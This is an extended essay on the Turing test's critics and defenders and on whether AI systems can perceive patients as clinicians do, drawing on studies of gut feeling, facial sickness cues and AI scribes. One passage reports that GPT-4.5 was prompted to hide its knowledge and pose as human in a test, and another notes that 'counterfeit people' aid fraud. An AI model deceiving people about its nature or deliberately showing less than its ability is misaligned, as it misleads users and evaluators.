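Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, starts from an estimate that the universe can store at most about 10¹²⁰ bits, which he generously raises to 10²⁰⁰. Because English is predictable, each character carries only about one bit of information, so each one the judge adds roughly doubles the number of messages the table must cover. After about 670 characters, which is about 140 words or less than a minute of speech, the table needs more than 10²⁰⁰ entries. Shieber (2014), in *There can be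 no Turing-Test–passing memorizing machines*, also accounts for the time signals need to travel across so large a memory. His blog post *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015) puts the new limit at a few seconds.

The limit is much lower for a real machine. LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed in San Diego, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At 16 bits each, they total about 6.5 × 10¹² bits, or roughly 2⁴³. A table of that size could cover only about 43 characters of conversation, the length of one short question. LLaMa therefore didn't pass by looking up whole conversations. It may still have relied heavily on familiar patterns, since people who chat with strangers tend to type the same few things.

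McDermott also disputes Block's claim that the table is no more intelligent than a toaster. Suppose scientists had written a program that modelled a human mind. Another program could work out its answer to every possible input in advance and store the answers in a table, without a team of writers. McDermott argues that the table would be the same program in a faster form, and that anyone who considered the original intelligent should be willing to consider the table intelligent too. Block would say that storing the answers removes exactly the processing that made the original intelligent. McDermott shows that Block's conclusion is less obvious than it looks, but he doesn't refute it.

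### Are judges too easily fooled?

In 1964 the philosopher Keith Gunderson mocked the imitation game with a toe-stepping game. An interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and tries to tell whether a man or a woman has stepped on it. Then a box of rocks, rigged to drop on the toe, replaces one of the players. If the interrogator can't tell the difference, the rocks have produced the same effect as a person, but nobody would say they have a person's abilities.

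The computer scientists Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford renewed the criticism in 1995. Jones and Bergen explain that both papers raise the worry that people are poor judges of intelligence because they see minds in very simple machines. Block made the same complaint about ELIZA, noting that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private. If judges are this easily fooled, a pass may show only a weakness in the judge.

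The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes Diane Proudfoot's view that a machine thinks if people in the game respond to it as a thinker. She rejects the assumption that a machine's intelligence is separate from a judge's reaction to it. Turing gives her some support, since he called intelligence an "emotional concept" in 1948. But anyone who takes this view needs to say which people's responses count. Otherwise, ELIZA would count as a thinker because Weizenbaum's secretary responded to it as one.

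A better reply is that she was not acting as a judge in a Turing test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a judge is trying to catch the machine, which has to withstand many such attempts. A few plain questions can be enough to expose it. In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News* (2014), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a millipede has. It answered two, or up to five for a Chernobyl mutant, and then said an ant has between two and four.

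Hayes and Ford objected on statistical grounds that a badly run experiment can look like a pass. The San Diego experiment largely avoids this problem, because interrogators could usually identify ELIZA as the machine. They also judged GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human more often than they chose the real person.

Few of the San Diego judges were testing for intelligence, though they were not especially gullible. Jones and Bergen sorted the judges' reasons for their verdicts. The most common kind, at 27 per cent, concerned style, such as a typing error or a turn of phrase. Another 23 per cent concerned the flow of the conversation, such as a player repeatedly avoiding questions. Many judges offered only a feeling that they "can just tell". Knowledge and reasoning came up much less often.

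### A machine that has to hide its strengths

When San Diego judges did mention knowledge, they often took a lack of it as a sign that a player was human, so a machine does better in this test if it appears to know less. One judge picked a player who "didn't know something that any AI should know". Verdicts based on such reasons were among the most accurate.

An intelligent machine that didn't resemble a person would fail the test. Turing foresaw this problem. He remarked that a man pretending to be a machine would do badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once, and he called the corresponding objection, that the test is unfair to machines, "a very strong one". A machine could also fail by being honest. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a machine that refuses to lie on moral grounds, which any judge could expose by asking whether it is a machine.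 In 19 per cent of games, judges in San Diego asked the players directly whether they were human.

Turing drew no conclusion from failure, so a highly intelligent machine that fails the test is not a counterexample. But the need to hide ability also makes a pass harder to interpret. GPT-4.5's persona instructions were to keep most replies under five words, leave out apostrophes and final full stops, and not pretend to "expansive world knowledge". Its win rate doubled with those instructions. The underlying model was the same in both conditions, so greater intelligence is very unlikely to explain the increase, and the model may have shown less of its ability when following the instructions.

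Jones and Bergen accept that judges' interest in style partly supports this criticism. They argue that style can't be the whole explanation, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than a real person who was also trying to. Although a machine can lose because of superficial faults, they say, it needs more than superficial tricks to win. This argument would be convincing if judges had searched for deeper differences. But in a short exchange of small talk, both players may give adequate answers, and style may then decide the result. The comparison between the two sets of instructions suggests that it often did.

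Ford and Hayes concluded more generally in 1998 that a test for artificial intelligence should not focus on the intelligence of one species. This is a good reason not to make imitation the aim of research, but we can still learn something when a machine succeeds at imitation.

### The test as evidence

Turing's proposal allowed that something could fail the test and still be intelligent, so it was not a definition of intelligence. Much of the philosophical criticism assumes that it was. Block, for example, described it as an especially influential behaviourist definition, meaning one based purely on outward behaviour.

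The philosopher James Moor suggested in 1976 that a pass should count as good inductive evidence of thought. Such evidence can be strong without being conclusive, and later discoveries can overturn it. An observer who had thought Aunt Bertha intelligent could change their mind if engineers opened her up and found a table. Douglas Stalker objected that the machine's computational procedure explained a pass better than thought did, and Moor replied that intelligence explained it at least as well. Stalker's explanation doesn't exclude Moor's, because a description of how something works doesn't rule out that it thinks. People think, for example, even though their brain cells follow the laws of chemistry.

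The strength of the evidence depends on the questions. Daniel Dennett, who defended the test in *Can Machines Think?* (1985), called it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", provided that the judge could ask about anything. He compared it to a quick test of whether a city is great, which checks whether a visitor on a randomly chosen day can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt and a professional sports match, and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that passes almost certainly has much else to offer. But this kind of test works only if nobody prepares specially for it, because a small town that knew the list could hire some musicians, athletes and a cook, and rent a cheap Rembrandt.

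By Dennett's standard, the San Diego test was unrestricted in its rules but not in practice, because judges could ask anything but mostly made small talk. Choosing a persona that had done well in trial games is also a little like knowing some of the questions in advance.

Shieber tried to quantify the strength of the evidence. He borrowed the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which one party convinces another of a claim by answering random challenges. Suppose Peter says two complicated networks have different structures and Victoria wants to check. She secretly picks one, scrambles its layout and asks him which it was. He can work it out every time if the structures differ, but if they are the same he can only guess, and his chance of guessing right k times in a row is 1 in 2ᵏ. If he keeps answering correctly, Victoria's remaining doubt soon becomes negligible, though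 she never gets a proof in the ordinary sense.

A Turing test could work in a similar way. Shieber says that a machine has a general capacity for conversation if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Judges try k of these at random, and the machine does well in more than three-quarters. The chance that a machine without the capacity would do so well is then less than

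e^(−k/16).

After 100 conversations this is about 1 in 500, and after 1,000 about 1 in 10²⁷. (For 300 conversations, Shieber prints 1 in 10¹⁰, but his formula gives about 1 in 140 million.) Together with the limit on memory, this meets Block's objection for any machine that could exist. Shieber claims only that, and leaves open whether another objection to the test succeeds.

The calculation assumes random sampling. Shieber compares it to throwing darts at a board to estimate how much of it is red, which works only if the darts land all over the board. The San Diego judges mostly made small talk, so their games are good evidence that the persona machines can handle small talk, but weak evidence about mathematics, planning or anything else that judges rarely raised.

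Richard Glover called for a new benchmark in *The Turing test is no longer fit for purpose*, published in The Skeptic in September 2026. He praised Turing's paper but complained that people treat the test as "some sort of magical talisman", as though nobody had learned anything about computers, brains or intelligence since 1950. The paper *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) predicts that, with no accepted definition of human intelligence, people will end up judging machines by the tasks they can perform.

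Jones and Bergen defend the test on more modest grounds than Dennett did. Most benchmarks are fixed lists of narrow questions, and a model may score well because its training data included similar ones. In a Turing test, the judge can follow up on suspicious or weak answers. Jones and Bergen think the test should be used alongside other evidence, and that no single test could settle whether a machine is intelligent. They also describe it as fundamentally a test of humanlikeness, which concedes much of Glover's argument. Passing is evidence that a machine has some of the social and verbal abilities that people count as part of intelligence. A better way to find out how well it reasons is to give it problems to solve and let it use all its ability.

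### Standing in for a person

The San Diego results bear most directly on what Jones and Bergen call substitutability, whether a machine can take a person's place without the other party noticing. Arguments about lookup tables and Chinese rooms don't affect this conclusion, because the experiment measured substitutability directly. With its persona, GPT-4.5 could replace a stranger in a few minutes of typed chat.

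A machine's ability to substitute for a person matters even if the machine understands and feels nothing. Dennett, who had defended the test in 1985, warned in 2023 that "counterfeit people", machines that pass as human, damage trust between real people as forged banknotes damage a currency. Jones and Bergen expect such machines to help fraudsters and anyone who wants to influence opinion through what look like ordinary conversations.

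Passing for a person is different from being able to do that person's job. A machine could pass as a doctor by imitating how doctors write, including when they are tired or mistaken. Turing's ideal player would deliberately get a sum wrong to seem human, but a machine should not do that when calculating a child's dose of morphine.

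## Why might a machine that converses well still fail to perceive a patient?

The right dose of morphine for a child depends on the child's weight, pain and breathing, and a worried parent may describe only some of these. Clinicians who doubt that a machine could care for patients unaided often argue from facts like this. Their argument runs:

1. Good care needs information that patients do not put into words.
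2. Clinicians pick up that information by looking, listening, touching and smelling.
3. Machines do not pick it up.
4. Therefore machines cannot deliver good care alone.

Patients certainly leave things unsaid, and babies and unconscious people say nothing at all. How reliably clinicians notice the rest varies with the sign and the observer. The statement that machines do not pick it up is harder to assess, because it combines three claims:

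- **Missing signal:** the machine never receives the information. A chatbot that only reads text cannot hear a wheeze.
- **Misreading:** the machine receives the information and gets its meaning wrong. Software might count a patient's breaths correctly but mistake an infection for anxiety.
- **No understanding:** the machine has no body or feelings, so it cannot grasp what the information means, however good its sensors are. It might label a grimace "pain" without knowing what pain is.

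A microphone would let a machine hear a wheeze, but it would not help a machine that needs a body to understand. Evidence for one of these claims may therefore have no bearing on the others.

### From wisdom to the senses

The case for doctors over machines has not always depended on sight, touch or smell. Powell (2019), for example, doubted in *Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* that medical chatbots would ever pass Turing's test in complex consultations. Powell, a health researcher at Oxford, wrote that doctors often need "wisdom rather than intelligence". He argued that many medical decisions involve value judgements and that doctor and patient need empathy to reach a decision together.

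Other clinicians were already worried that a chatbot would miss what they see and hear in a patient. For *Health Professionals’ Views on the Use of Conversational Agents for Health Care*, MacNeill, MacNeill and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 Canadian physicians, nurses and mental health professionals in 2021. A social worker wondered whether a chatbot could hear a voice choking or see eyes filling with tears. A psychologist described clients who say they are fine but look as if they haven't showered in six days. Only two of the 24 had ever used a health care chatbot, so their views were mostly expectations.

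AI systems have since become much better at typed consultations, and the argument has shifted to the physical signs of illness. In *The Warmth of Medicine*, Yang and Liu (2026), two Shanghai endocrinologists, accept that AI has matched or beaten clinicians at taking a history and at diagnostic reasoning in text-based tests. But they argue that a doctor also judges how ill someone is from beads of sweat on the forehead, cold hands, a trembling voice or a firm lump under the fingers. Their paper was published in June 2026 but cites no trial in which an AI system met patients over video.

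They also switch between two conclusions. When discussing the senses, they write that algorithms cannot "yet" substitute for a doctor's presence, but they end by saying that human physicians "can never be replaced". Evidence about current machines can support the first claim but not the second. In *Will AI Replace Physicians in the Near Future?*, a group of Polish doctors and engineers (Obuchowicz, Piórkowski and colleagues, 2026) make a more careful forecast. They expect AI to assist physicians without replacing them over the next 5 to 10 years, and they regard anything later as speculation.

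### An old man in a waiting room

The argument's most persuasive example comes from the American physician Danielle Ofri, in the New York Times opinion article *Why AI Can't Replace Your Doctor*. She describes seeing an 86-year-old man, her patient for almost 25 years, in the waiting room and knowing at once that she would admit him to hospital. His breathing wasn't necessarily heavy, but something in its "contour" caught her eye, or maybe it was the look on his face. Ofri uses AI tools, and she contrasts the man she saw with the description she might have typed into one.

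| Information about the patient | In a typed summary? | What a machine would need to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, heart failure, diabetes, gout | Yes | The summary |
| Worsening kidney function | Only after a blood test | A reason to order the test |
| Pattern of breathing | No | A camera or a chest sensor |
| Facial expression | No | A camera |
| How both differed from his usual state | No | Recordings of earlier visits |
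| Family crisis that had upset his eating | No | A question and an honest answer |

Only some of the missing items require eyes. A chatbot could have learned about the family crisis by asking, though the patient might not have told it. Only someone who had known him for a long time could notice that he looked different from usual, so a doctor meeting him for the first time would have missed that too. A blood test would have shown the kidney problem, but somebody first had to suspect that he was ill enough to need one, as Ofri did when she glanced at him.

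Anyone who knows only a man's age and diagnoses has to reason from other patients like him. Ofri objects that an AI tool evaluates "some statistical average" of 86-year-old men with these diseases instead of the man across the room, but a colleague in another city who received the same few lines would be no better placed than the machine. Her example shows how little a summary contains, but it doesn't compare a doctor with a machine that could also see the waiting room.

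It is also a single case, in which her impression proved right. To find out how accurate such impressions are, researchers would have to count how often she suspected something was wrong with patients who turned out to be well, and how often she thought seriously ill patients were well.

### When the signal never arrives

A machine cannot infer a sign that left no trace in the information it received. In the earlier example of patients with coughs, hearing crackles raised the probability of pneumonia from 20 to 50 per cent. Without chest sounds, even a chatbot that reasons perfectly would have to keep its estimate at 20 per cent, unless the patient's answers gave it some other clue.

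Obuchowicz and colleagues found no system suitable for clinical use that could touch patients in a standardised way to judge the stiffness of tissue. They also found that diagnostic software lacked a sense of smell and a standard way to assess how someone walks. Wearable sensors, touch-sensitive devices and robots can capture some of this information, but the team judged that nobody had integrated or validated them well enough for routine bedside use. Their review covers research up to September 2025 and doesn't estimate how many diagnoses depend on the missing information.

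Software that listens to a whole consultation can still miss much of it. Many clinicians now use ambient scribes, AI tools that record a visit and draft the notes. Lucas Seuren, Robin Williams and Kathrin Cresswell of the University of Edinburgh reviewed research on these tools in *BMJ Digital Health & AI* in September 2026. They screened 1,333 search results and kept 27 articles, 13 of them empirical studies, according to Medical Economics' *AI scribes fail to note patient experiences, U.K. review finds* (2026).

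The reviewers say AI scribes have a "written language bias" because they convert speech into text and then work only from the text. STV News' *AI scribes failing to capture 'vital information' when generating medical notes* quotes their warning that scribes cannot capture what a clinician learns from "gestures, facial expressions, movement and emotional affect". Transcripts also leave out silence, which may mean that a patient is hesitating, and speech-recognition software tends to drop or garble an "um" or a "hmm" that conveys doubt.

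The physical examination is missing too, unless the doctor describes it aloud. "You have to narrate it," said Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco. The software then receives a spoken report of what the clinician perceived.

This evidence is weaker than the headlines suggest. The Edinburgh reviewers acknowledge that their analysis of risks relies largely on editorials and opinion pieces. *Beyond Time Saved*, a separate analysis of how to evaluate scribes, treats damage to communication or to the patient's story as a hypothesis to test, not an established harm. Doctors' own notes also omit many gestures, and the reviewers say it is still an open question how scribes compare with existing ways of writing notes. The doctor using the scribe has also seen the patient, so the omissions are more dangerous if another clinician or machine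 later makes decisions from the note alone.

The main reply to the clinicians' argument is that text-only systems miss signals that other machines could receive. A system connected to the camera and microphone in a patient's phone could see and hear the patient. Researchers can then test the Canadian social worker's doubt by measuring how well the system recognises a choking voice in video consultations. The clinicians' argument remains much stronger for touch and smell, which a phone doesn't transmit.

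To find out whether a particular system fails to perceive patients, researchers would need to establish what information it receives and how much the missing signs affect care. They could test the effect on care by comparing doctors who examine patients in person with doctors who read only a transcript of what each patient said. If both groups made equally good decisions, the missing signs would matter little for those cases. If the transcript readers did much worse, a text-only machine would face the same disadvantage, however well it reasoned.

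### When the machine misreads what it receives

Once a machine has a camera, the argument has to rest on interpretation. One reason to expect machines to fall short is that clinicians often can't explain how they interpret what they see. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People can pick out a familiar face in a crowd, for example, without being able to say which features they recognise. Ofri's account fits his description because she was sure that her patient was ill but unsure whether his breathing or his expression had alerted her.

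Tacit knowledge is a problem for a text-only system because a doctor can't type in a sign that she can't name. It was also a problem for programmers who wrote rules by hand, as Weizenbaum did for ELIZA, because they couldn't write rules for a skill that nobody could describe. But current AI systems learn mainly from examples. A program trained on enough chest X-rays labelled with diagnoses can pick up patterns that no radiologist has put into words.

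Polanyi used chest X-rays to illustrate tacit learning. A medical student at first sees little in them except the heart and ribs, and learns to see signs of disease only after weeks of looking at films while an expert discusses them. Machines have turned out to be good at this. Obuchowicz and colleagues describe programs that learned to detect pneumonia or fluid around the lungs and could also infer a patient's age, sex and smoking status from the same images, which radiologists cannot do reliably. Other programs inferred blood pressure and long-term blood sugar levels from photographs of the retina. The fact that experts rely on tacit knowledge is therefore a poor reason to think that machines can't interpret what they see.

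A better reason is that machines may not have had suitable examples to learn from. Hospitals store X-rays with patients' records, but they rarely film someone crossing a waiting room and link the film to what later happened to that person. Machines can also do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Obuchowicz and colleagues warn that a model trained at one large cancer centre may fail in a community hospital with different scanners and patients. They cite a study of pneumonia detection in which performance dropped markedly on images from other hospitals. A system that interprets breathing correctly in a well-lit clinic might make mistakes with a patient under blankets on a dim ward.

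The Polish team also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be very hard for machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that engineers could get computers to play draughts as well as an adult but struggled to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, since animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent. Feeling an abdomen combines perception and movement. A robot would have to press firmly enough to find a lump but gently enough not to cause harm, and adjust when the patient flinched.

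Moravec described what engineers had found difficult, which doesn't establish what they can eventually do. Machines have become very good at interpreting medical images, but Obuchowicz and colleagues found none ready to palpate patients. They call the barriers to replacing doctors "structural rather than merely technological", but also write that AI will remain an assistant until it can interact physically with patients. This implies that better technology could remove at least that barrier.

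A fair test for misreading would give doctors and machines the same recordings. If doctors recognised more cases of serious illness without raising more false alarms, the machine would be failing to detect or interpret something in the recordings. Researchers could tell these two failures apart by asking for the breathing rate as well as the diagnosis. They should use recordings of real patients, not actors, from hospitals that supplied none of the training data.

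### Does understanding require a body?

A machine that passed such a test might still lack a doctor's experience of the things its words refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compares a machine that knows only words to someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary. Each definition leads only to more words, so the learner cannot work out what any of them mean unless experience has already tied some of them to things. He calls this the symbol grounding problem. On his view, a doctor understands "crackles" partly because she has heard them.

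For this reason, Harnad (1991) proposed a harder version of Turing's test in *Other Bodies, Other Minds*. In the Total Turing Test, the candidate must be a robot that can do everything real people do in the world of objects and people, in a way that people can't distinguish from how a real person does it. It may look like a robot, but it must recognise and handle objects as well as describe them.

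Harnad thinks that this version escapes Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle could follow a rulebook for Chinese without understanding the language. To make the same argument about a machine that sees, he would have to do everything the machine does, including what its camera does. If he looked at the scene himself, he would see it, and if he only received the camera's output, he would be doing only part of what the machine does.

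Harnad also holds that behaviour is no evidence that anyone else has a mind, and that people attribute minds to one another by intuition. Hauser objected in *Reaping the whirlwind* (1993) that this conflicts with the proposal for a robot test. If no behaviour makes a mind even probable, it is hard to see why adding more kinds of behaviour would improve the test.

Harnad strongly doubted that a machine without a robot's abilities could pass even the typed test. The psychologist Robert French went further in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), arguing that a careful judge could expose any machine that had not lived a human life in a human body, which made a harder test unnecessary. The judge would first ask a large sample of people to rate things like the smell of a hospital corridor, or "Flugly" as the name of a glamorous actress. She would then put the same questions to both players and judge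 to be human the one whose ratings were closer to the sample's.

French also suggested small experiments with the body. A player presses both palms together, folds down the two middle fingers so that their knuckles touch, and tries to separate the other pairs of fingertips one at a time. The ring fingers won't move apart. Anyone with hands can discover this in seconds, but a machine without them would need a detailed theory of the muscles or somebody else's report of the result.

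If French was right, a careful judge could expose any machine that converses like a person but can't perceive a patient. The machines that passed the Turing test in San Diego had no human bodies, and judges could ask them questions such as "what does warmth feel like?", an example given by Jones and Bergen. French could reply that those judges had no prepared list of questions and no survey of human answers. Harnad had imagined a conversation with no time limit.

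But questions like French's have also proved easier than he expected. Peter Turney's reply, *Answering Subcognitive Turing Test Questions*, used a search engine covering about 350 million web pages to measure how much more often two terms occurred together than chance would predict. This method gave humanlike answers to a sample of French's questions, and Turney noted that French seemed to agree. People write a lot about fresh bread and hospital corridors, so a program can learn which smells people like without being able to smell. In *Dusting Off the Turing Test* (2012), French considered what would follow if advances in data analysis produced a computer that could answer a million such questions.

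Knowing what people write about smells is different from smelling. *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier study in which AI models tried to identify scents from people's descriptions and succeeded only 27.5 per cent of the time. A language model may have read about the fruity breath of uncontrolled diabetes, but it can't use that fact at the bedside unless a person or a sensor detects the smell.

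It is unclear how much contact with the world a machine would need to understand words. Harnad (2024), in *Language Writ Large*, says that Helen Keller, though blind and deaf, clearly had all the sensory and motor capacity she needed to ground her language, so understanding language doesn't require every sense. But Keller could have understood the words "heart murmur" without being able to hear one. Similarly, a machine with enough experience to understand medical language might still lack the senses to examine a patient.

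Harnad's test would not be the right examination for a machine doctor either. Like Turing's, it measures resemblance to people, so a robot that never missed a heart murmur might fail it. Narrower versions, such as the nonverbal test for robots in *React to This (RTT)* (2025), have the same problem.

The strictest version of the claim is that perception requires feeling as well as a body. *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019), a commentary that draws on Harnad's work, holds that sensorimotor activity is "only perceptual if it is felt". By that definition, a system that detected every infection on a ward but felt nothing would not perceive the patients. Yang and Liu similarly write that AI cannot understand a mother's anguish over her child's illness.

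Experiments can test these ideas only where they predict a difference in performance. If interpreting patients requires a body or feelings, a machine without them should keep making certain mistakes, even with plenty of training and the same recordings a doctor has. It might confuse pain with fear more often than people who have felt both. If it makes no such mistakes, a trial can't establish whether it feels anything, and Harnad accepts that no Turing test can guarantee a mind. A patient might still want a doctor who has feelings, but that wouldn't be a reason to expect the machine to miss a diagnosis.

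## How well do clinicians perceive patients?

Danielle Ofri correctly judged at a glance that her 86-year-old patient belonged in hospital. Emergency doctors routinely make such judgements, and *Sick or not sick* (2013) measured how accurate they are. Doctors at a teaching hospital, given very little information, made 266 predictions about whether 178 patients had a disease that threatened life or limb. They recognised 66 per cent of the seriously ill and correctly ruled out serious illness in 88 per cent of the others, a likelihood ratio of 5.7.

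A quick impression was therefore useful, but it missed one dangerously ill patient in three. Unlike Ofri, these doctors presumably hadn't known their patients for 25 years. They would also normally go on to question and examine them, so the result measures only the start of a consultation.

### Illness in a face

A patient's face is among the first things a doctor notices. In 2018 the Swedish researcher John Axelsson and his colleagues tested how well people can detect sickness from the face alone. They injected volunteers with a bacterial substance that makes the body react as if infected, and photographed them about two hours later. They also photographed the same people after a placebo injection. Observers who knew nothing about the volunteers then judged who was sick.

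TheJournal.ie reported that the observers correctly picked out 13 of the 16 people, or 81 per cent. The study's abstract, reproduced by MindBlog (2018), gives a more modest figure, an area under the curve of 0.62. This means that an observer shown one sick face and one healthy face would rate the sick one as sicker about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The two figures are compatible because the 81 per cent counts the people whom the observers could tell apart as a group, and a group can be right about a face that many of its members misjudge.

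The sick volunteers had paler lips and skin, more drooping eyelids and a more downturned mouth. In *Discriminating between sick and healthy faces based on early sickness cues*, 683 people judged similar photographs and also beat chance. The women were faster and more accurate than the men. *Human sickness detection is not dependent on cultural experience* found the same ability in Swedes, Mexicans and the Seri, an indigenous people of Mexico, but its photographs showed only 13 people, all of whom looked white. *Training Improves Avoidance of Natural Sick Faces* reports that people are usually less than 70 per cent accurate.

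These experiments tested the public, not clinicians, and volunteers two hours into an experimentally induced illness probably look healthier than most people on a hospital ward. In *Quantification of facial cues for acute illness*, Cramer, Cox and colleagues (2025) searched for research on adults in hospital and found 13 studies describing 35 facial cues, most of which appeared in only one study. A computer program in one of the 13 scored 0.67 at telling healthy people from experimentally ill ones, close to the score of Axelsson's observers on a different test. Illness shows in the face to some extent, but nobody has established how accurately trained clinicians recognize it there.

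### Family doctors' gut feeling

The best-known evidence for clinical intuition comes from *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012), a study in Flanders, Belgium. After each consultation, family doctors and community paediatricians recorded both their clinical impression, based on the history, observation and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong. The analysis covered 3,890 children, 21 of whom were admitted to hospital with a serious infection such as pneumonia.

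In 3,369 of the children, the doctor's clinical impression was reassuring. Six of them turned out to have a serious infection. The doctors had a gut feeling about 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six, so the likelihood ratio was

(2 ÷ 6) ÷ (44 ÷ 3,363) ≈ 25.5.

Few signs in medicine are that strong. Bayes' rule, the same calculation as for crackles and pneumonia, shows what the gut feeling meant for a particular child. Before taking it into account, the odds of serious infection were 6 to 3,363, or about 1 to 560. Afterwards they were

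(1 ÷ 560) × 25.5 ≈ 1 ÷ 22.

Odds of 1 to 22 are a probability of about 4 per cent. The gut feeling had made serious infection about 25 times more likely, yet 44 of the 46 children who prompted it did not have one. The doctors had false alarms about only 1.3 per cent of the children without a serious infection, but there were 3,363 of these children, 560 for every child who had one, so even that low rate produced 44 false alarms.

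The same skill would look much better in a hospital where one child in ten had a serious infection. If the likelihood ratio stayed at 25.5, a gut feeling would raise the probability of infection from 10 to 74 per cent. A reported accuracy for a doctor or a machine is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the illness was among the patients tested.

Whether 44 false alarms are too many depends on what the doctor does next. When a child prompts a gut feeling, Van den Bruel and colleagues want the doctor to do a full examination, ask a more experienced colleague and tell the parents what to watch for. They don't recommend sending every such child to hospital. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work to catch two dangerous infections. But four of the six ill children hadn't prompted a gut feeling, so its absence was not very reassuring.

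These results all depend on two children. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the likelihood ratio is 7.9 to 82, so the probability after a gut feeling could be from about 1 to 13 per cent.

Doctors were more likely to have a gut feeling about a child who was drowsy, didn't laugh or was breathing abnormally, all of which they could see. But one of the strongest influences was a parent's concern that this illness was different from earlier ones. The researchers had told the doctors beforehand that parents' behaviour might give rise to a gut feeling, which may have strengthened the link. Even so, some of what doctors experience as intuition about a child seems to come from listening to a parent, and a chatbot could get part of the same information by asking the right question.

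A larger English study gave much weaker support for gut feeling. Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues (2018), in *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, followed 8,394 children who had seen a family doctor or nurse with a cough and a respiratory infection. The clinicians reported a gut feeling for 20 per cent of them. Of those children, 1.8 per cent went into hospital within 30 days, compared with 0.7 per cent of the rest. These figures give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.9.

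Even this small advantage disappeared once Turnbull and colleagues accounted for other signs and symptoms, particularly wheezing and recession, in which the skin sucks in around the ribs as a child struggles to breathe. The clinicians' gut feeling probably came from noticing such signs. If so, a machine that detected them reliably would not need an equivalent of the gut feeling.

The two studies may have measured different things. A feeling prompted by one child in five is closer to ordinary concern than to a rare sense of alarm. Turnbull and colleagues also looked at the 242 children who prompted a gut feeling even though clinicians had rated them as only mildly ill, which is nearer to the Flemish definition. They found no link with admission, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fairly strong one. Gut feeling did affect treatment, since clinicians gave antibiotics to 82 per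 cent of the children who prompted it, compared with 26 per cent of the others.

Doctors may be better at ruling out serious illness in children than at detecting it. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of 162 feverish children in an emergency department, a gut feeling that something was wrong had limited value, especially when it came from a trainee. A sense of reassurance was more useful, with a likelihood ratio of 8.8 for the absence of a serious bacterial infection.

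Gut feeling may also work better when combined with other signs. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule that treats a child as low risk only if the doctor has no gut feeling that something is wrong and the child has no breathlessness, no temperature above 39.5°C and, at the age of 1 to 2½, no diarrhoea. The rule has a sensitivity of 97 per cent and a specificity of 87 per cent, so a child it classes as low risk is very unlikely to have a serious infection. A machine could check for the other three signs with a thermometer, a camera and some questions, but the rule would still need a doctor's gut feeling.

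Even a doctor who has a gut feeling may not act on it. One Flemish doctor had a gut feeling about a drowsy, inconsolable one-year-old but diagnosed an asthma attack and did not refer the child, who had pneumonia. *A systematic review of the organizational, environmental, professional and child and family* factors that delay children's admission to hospital also found that family doctors didn't always act on such feelings. Some failed to recognise serious illness even in children with a fever and the purple rash that can signal a blood infection.

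### Nurses' worry

Nurses on a ward see the same patients for hours, so they have more chance than a family doctor to notice a change. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a 2015 review, found that nurses often described being worried before a patient's vital signs changed. But all the studies it covered were retrospective, and a nurse who knows that a patient collapsed may remember being more worried than she was.

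*The fifth vital sign* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) avoided this problem by recording the worry first. Nurses on four wards at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota scored their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 at the start of every shift and again whenever their view changed. The study covered 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift). A score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for a transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours, and a score of 4 alone had a ratio of 40.4.

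Transfers to intensive care were rare, at 0.15 per cent of patients a day, so even after a score of 4 only about one patient in 17 was transferred. That figure understates the nurses' accuracy, because staff can treat many deteriorating patients on the ward. Reviewers who didn't know the scores examined 492 cases in which nurses had suspected deterioration and confirmed 380 (77 per cent).

Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that the nurses predicted transfers better than most published early warning scores, which combine vital signs into a single number. But the researchers didn't test such a score on the same patients. The nurses could also see the vital signs, so we can't tell how much of their accuracy came from intuition and how much from reading the chart. And a worried nurse calls a doctor, who may then arrange the transfer, so the worry could be part of the cause.

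When a patient's score rose to 4 during a shift, the nurse called a doctor or another senior clinician 98 per cent of the time, but that person came in only 43 per cent of cases. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) note in *When Nurses Worry* that hospitals often accept a nurse's worry as a reason to call for help, although what counts as worry isn't always clear.

A group of American researchers has found a way to use this worry without asking nurses to score it. Nurses tend to check a patient more often when they are concerned, and every check leaves a time stamp in the hospital's records. A system called CONCERN uses these patterns to warn staff. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a randomised trial, patients on wards with the system had a 35.6 per cent lower risk of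 death than those on other wards. The trial tested the whole system, including its display and staff training, so the time stamps may explain only part of the benefit.

Wan and colleagues then used records from 63,285 intensive care admissions to measure what the time stamps add. They used models to predict, 12 hours ahead, which patients would die or have a cardiac arrest. Alarms from a standard vital-sign score were right 12 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for a model that used only how often nurses had recorded observations and 26 per cent for a model that used both. Even the combined model identified only 28 per cent of the patients who deteriorated. Its improvement over the vital-sign score also depends on nurses deciding whom to check, so a hospital that replaced those nurses with sensors would lose the signal.

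### Two doctors, one knee

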